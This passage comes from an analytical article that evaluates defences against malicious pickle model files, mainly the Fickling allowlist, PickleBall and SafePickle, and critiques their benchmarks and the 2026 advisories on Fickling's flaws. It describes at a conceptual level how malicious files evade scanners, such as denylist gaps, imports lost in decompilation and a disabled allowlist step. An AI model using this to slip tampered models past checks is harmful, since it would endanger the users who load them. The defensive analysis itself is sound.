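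1. It cannot run code or cause code to run, in any form.
2. It cannot read or change an object's attributes or items.
3. It cannot import other Python objects or reach ones already in memory.
4. It cannot start another round of loading saved objects, even indirectly.

The first condition rules out direct attacks like the "Hello World!" example. The others rule out imports that look harmless but could enable an attack. For example, a file that can access an object's attributes could reach a function that is not on the list, or replace a model's functions as Sleepy Pickle did. A file that can start a second round of loading could bring in unchecked instructions.

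Milanov argues that a file cannot carry an exploit if all its imports meet these conditions. His team concluded from published papers, blog posts about pickle attacks, and its own experience that an allowlist blocks every known technique. That is a good reason to expect the list to stop known attacks, but it doesn't prove that no others exist.

The conditions also apply to each import separately. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get past their tool, PickleBall, by combining permitted functions or giving them unexpected inputs. They knew of no such attack, but an attacker might get past Fickling the same way.

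The conditions can also be awkward to apply. Ohayon and colleagues point out that Python's built-in function for reading attributes is useful to attackers but also appears in the training-settings files that Transformers saves automatically. Under a strict reading of Milanov's second condition, Fickling has to block these very common files or make an exception for them.

Like safetensors, the allowlist does not check a model's weights. It should stop the code that Sleepy Pickle adds to a file, but if an attacker alters the weights and then saves the model normally, the file will load without an error.

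### The developers' benchmark

To build the list, Milanov's team inspected 3,000 pickle files from the top Hugging Face repositories and included the imports it judged harmless. Most popular models used the same few imports, so a small list could cover most files. The team then ran Fickling on clean files from public repositories and on a set of malicious files. Trail of Bits reports that Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones.

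The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the team made the malicious files by injecting attack code into files from the clean set. An allowlist blocks any import that isn't on it, so a working one should catch such files almost by definition. In a harder test, skilled attackers would try to build an exploit using only permitted imports. Milanov relies on a manual code review to ensure those imports are safe, but he doesn't describe the review.

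The 99% is also hard to interpret because Milanov does not give the number of files in the benchmark or say whether the clean set was separate from the 3,000 files used to build the allowlist. If the two overlapped, the developers had already approved many of the imports in the test, and Fickling might block more files from less popular repositories.

Even at a 1% error rate, Fickling will block about 100 of every 10,000 clean files a company loads, and someone has to decide whether to reject each file or add its imports to the allowlist. There may be fewer than 100 separate decisions, because one added import can unblock several files. But each addition applies to every file the program loads from then on, so if someone allows an unsafe import to unblock a harmless file, a later malicious file can use it too.

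If ten of the 10,000 files were malicious, as in the earlier example of a model hub, Fickling would block about 110 files at the benchmark's rates, about 100 of them harmless. A developer who has approved dozens of harmless files may not look closely at the next one. Trail of Bits warns users to make sure any import they add to the allowlist is safe, and offers to review imports for people who are unsure.

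### Shorter lists and lists made for each library

PyTorch's weights-only unpickler permits a small set of imports chosen for models made with PyTorch itself. Kellas and colleagues used Fickling to list the imports in the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 pickle-only repositories without loading the files. They left out 74 repositories whose models they could not download or analyse. The unpickler would refuse a file in 219 of the remaining 1,426 repositories, or 15.4%. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

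The 15.4% and Fickling's 1% are not directly comparable, because one is a share of repositories and the other a share of files, and the samples differ. Fickling's list probably accepts more models, since its developers drew it from popular files instead of limiting it to what PyTorch needs. A longer list is more convenient, but each extra import gives the reviewers another chance to make a mistake.

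The refused models also give some support to Milanov's view that a small list can cover most files. Together, the 219 repositories needed only 36 imports that PyTorch did not permit, many of them from major libraries such as Transformers. Kellas and colleagues did not test whether those 36 would meet Milanov's conditions.

To build its policy for a library, PickleBall starts with the kind of model the user expects to load and identifies the types of object it contains. It then examines the definitions of those types, and continues until it finds nothing new. The resulting policy lists the imports a file may use and, within those, the functions it may call. Fickling uses the same list for everything, whereas PickleBall keeps a function that only one library needs unavailable to models from other libraries.

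Python code does not always show what an object will contain, so PickleBall sometimes blocks an import that a harmless model needs. To reduce these failures, it replaces each blocked import with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder. The researchers also had to make small manual changes to some libraries before PickleBall could analyse them.

Ohayon and colleagues object that if an attacker tampers with a library, PickleBall will treat the attacker's functions as legitimate. That is true, but a user who installs such a library already risks running the attacker's code, whatever model they load. The group's complaint about upkeep is stronger, because users have to make a new policy whenever a library changes. Fickling's ready-made list spares users that work.

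### What SafePickle tested

Ohayon and colleagues also compared Fickling with the scanner they present in *SafePickle*. Their main collection had 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. By their figures, Fickling correctly classified 57.14% of the malicious files and 85.71% of the harmless ones, far below the results Milanov reported.

Ohayon and colleagues appear to have tested Fickling's static analysis rather than its load-time check. They describe Fickling as a decompiler that issues rule-based warnings, and they compare it with other scanners that inspect files without loading them. They identify the exact version of the code but not the command they ran.

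The results cannot cover the whole collection either. Of 79 malicious files, 57.14% would be 45.14 files, and neither 45 nor 46 out of 79 gives that percentage. The reported F1 score does not fit the full collection either. F1 combines the share of malicious files that a scanner catches with the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × files caught ÷ (2 × files caught + false alarms + missed files)

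Applied to all 727 files, the stated rates would give about 45.1 malicious files caught, 33.9 missed and 92.6 false alarms. F1 would then be 90.2 ÷ (90.2 + 92.6 + 33.9), or about 42%, but the paper reports 62.75%. All three reported figures fit only if Fickling classified 77 files (28 malicious and 49 harmless) or exactly twice as many of each. Ohayon and colleagues recorded failed scans separately, so Fickling probably failed on at least 573 of the 727 files.

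One likely cause is that many model files are archives with a pickle file inside. To label their collection, the researchers used a tool that finds the pickle data inside each file and passes it to Fickling's decompiler. They say they inspected every file this way, which suggests that Fickling could read the pickle data once another program had found it.

In a smaller test on five real malicious files, Fickling caught one, while PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four. On the PickleBall collection, Fickling caught 88.24% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged almost 43% of the harmless ones. These results are evidence against Milanov's 2024 advice to scan unavoidable pickle files with Fickling, at least for users who run the static analysis directly on downloaded models, but they provide little evidence about the load-time allowlist.

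### The flaws reported in 2026

Security advisories published in 2026 describe at least nine flaws in Fickling's static analysis or in how programs apply it. Several were gaps in the denylist, as Milanov's argument would predict. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22609* (2026) reports that the list omitted several high-risk modules, and Trail of Bits responded by adding five. GitLab's *GHSA-83pf-v6qq-pwmr* (2026) describes files that could open network connections and still be rated likely safe. GitLab also recorded another gap that let an attacker read files on a server that relied on the check. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2149* (2026) lists three more missing modules.

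A longer denylist would not have fixed the flaws in Fickling's decompiler. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22612* (2026) explains that some imports disappeared while Fickling was turning a file's instructions into Python code, so the analysis never examined them. GitLab's *GHSA-mxhj-88fx-4pcv* (2026), dated 24 February, describes function calls that disappeared in a similar way. A day later, GitLab recorded another way to hide calls. In March, an advisory reproduced by the security firm Miggo reported that the automatic static check did not cover every way a program can load a pickle file.

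The table gives the versions affected by the main flaws.

| Date in 2026 | Flaw | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | High-risk modules missing from the denylist | Before 0.1.7 |
| 9 January | Imports lost during decompilation | Before 0.1.7 |
| 20 February | Network connections rated likely safe | Before 0.1.8 |
| March | Some ways of loading a file left unchecked | Up to 0.1.8 |
| 13 March | Denylist gap that exposed a server's files | Before 0.1.10 |
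| 4 July | Three more modules missing from the denylist | Up to 0.1.10 |
| 4 July | Allowlist step in the static analysis disabled | Up to 0.1.11 |

The last of these, CVE-2026-14535, matters most for Milanov's argument. The static analysis had an allowlist step to catch dangerous imports that the denylist missed. MITRE's *Fickling MLAllowlist analysis pass rendered inoperative by shared mutable state in AnalysisContext.shorten_code()* (2026) explains why that step did nothing. The allowlist step and an earlier step each worked correctly alone, but they shared a record of the imports that Fickling had already reported. The earlier step added every import to that record, including those it considered harmless, so the allowlist step skipped them all.

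The flaw probably did not affect the load-time allowlist, which checks imports separately as a file loads. MITRE says the flaw affected the static safety check and the function that loads a file after it passes that check. Its description does not mention the allowlist, but does not explicitly rule out an effect on it either.

The flaw does raise a question about Milanov's benchmark, because he does not say which part of Fickling it ran. He says his team built the load-time check after testing the allowlist. If the benchmark ran the static analysis, and the flaw was already present, the denylist may have caught the malicious files while the allowlist did nothing. Trail of Bits could settle this by repeating the benchmark with the load-time check and publishing the files.

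Version 0.1.12 fixed the fault but made the static allowlist step opt-in. The current release, 0.1.13, followed on 3 November 2026. According to Trail of Bits' documentation, any protection already in place stays on when a temporary static check ends. Anyone who wants the protection Milanov described in 2025 should turn on the load-time allowlist, because the ordinary static check does not provide it by default.

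### Milanov's 2024 verdict on restricted unpicklers

Milanov's 2024 dismissal of restricted unpicklers matched earlier advice from his firm, Trail of Bits. The firm wrote in 2021 that attackers could almost always get around such protections, and in March 2024 it called them "not a foolproof solution". Ohayon and colleagues cite *Pain Pickle*, a 2022 study by Nan-Jung Huang, Chih-Jen Huang and Shih-Kun Huang, as showing that attackers can bypass restricted unpicklers.

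The load-time check is itself a restricted unpickler, but Milanov's four conditions address a real weakness in such tools by excluding harmless-looking functions that lead to dangerous ones. The stricter list in the 2025 tool therefore partly answers his earlier objection.

It is still unclear whether the list is strict enough. A July 2026 study reported evading PyTorch's allowlist loader. Even with a good list, a loader can fail because of its own bugs, as the memory flaw Cherny found in PyTorch shows.

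Milanov's 2024 warning about dedicated attackers is consistent with the claim that the allowlist blocks all known techniques. It fits less well with his broader claim that a file with only safe imports cannot carry an exploit at all, because dedicated attackers are the people most likely to look for unpublished techniques.
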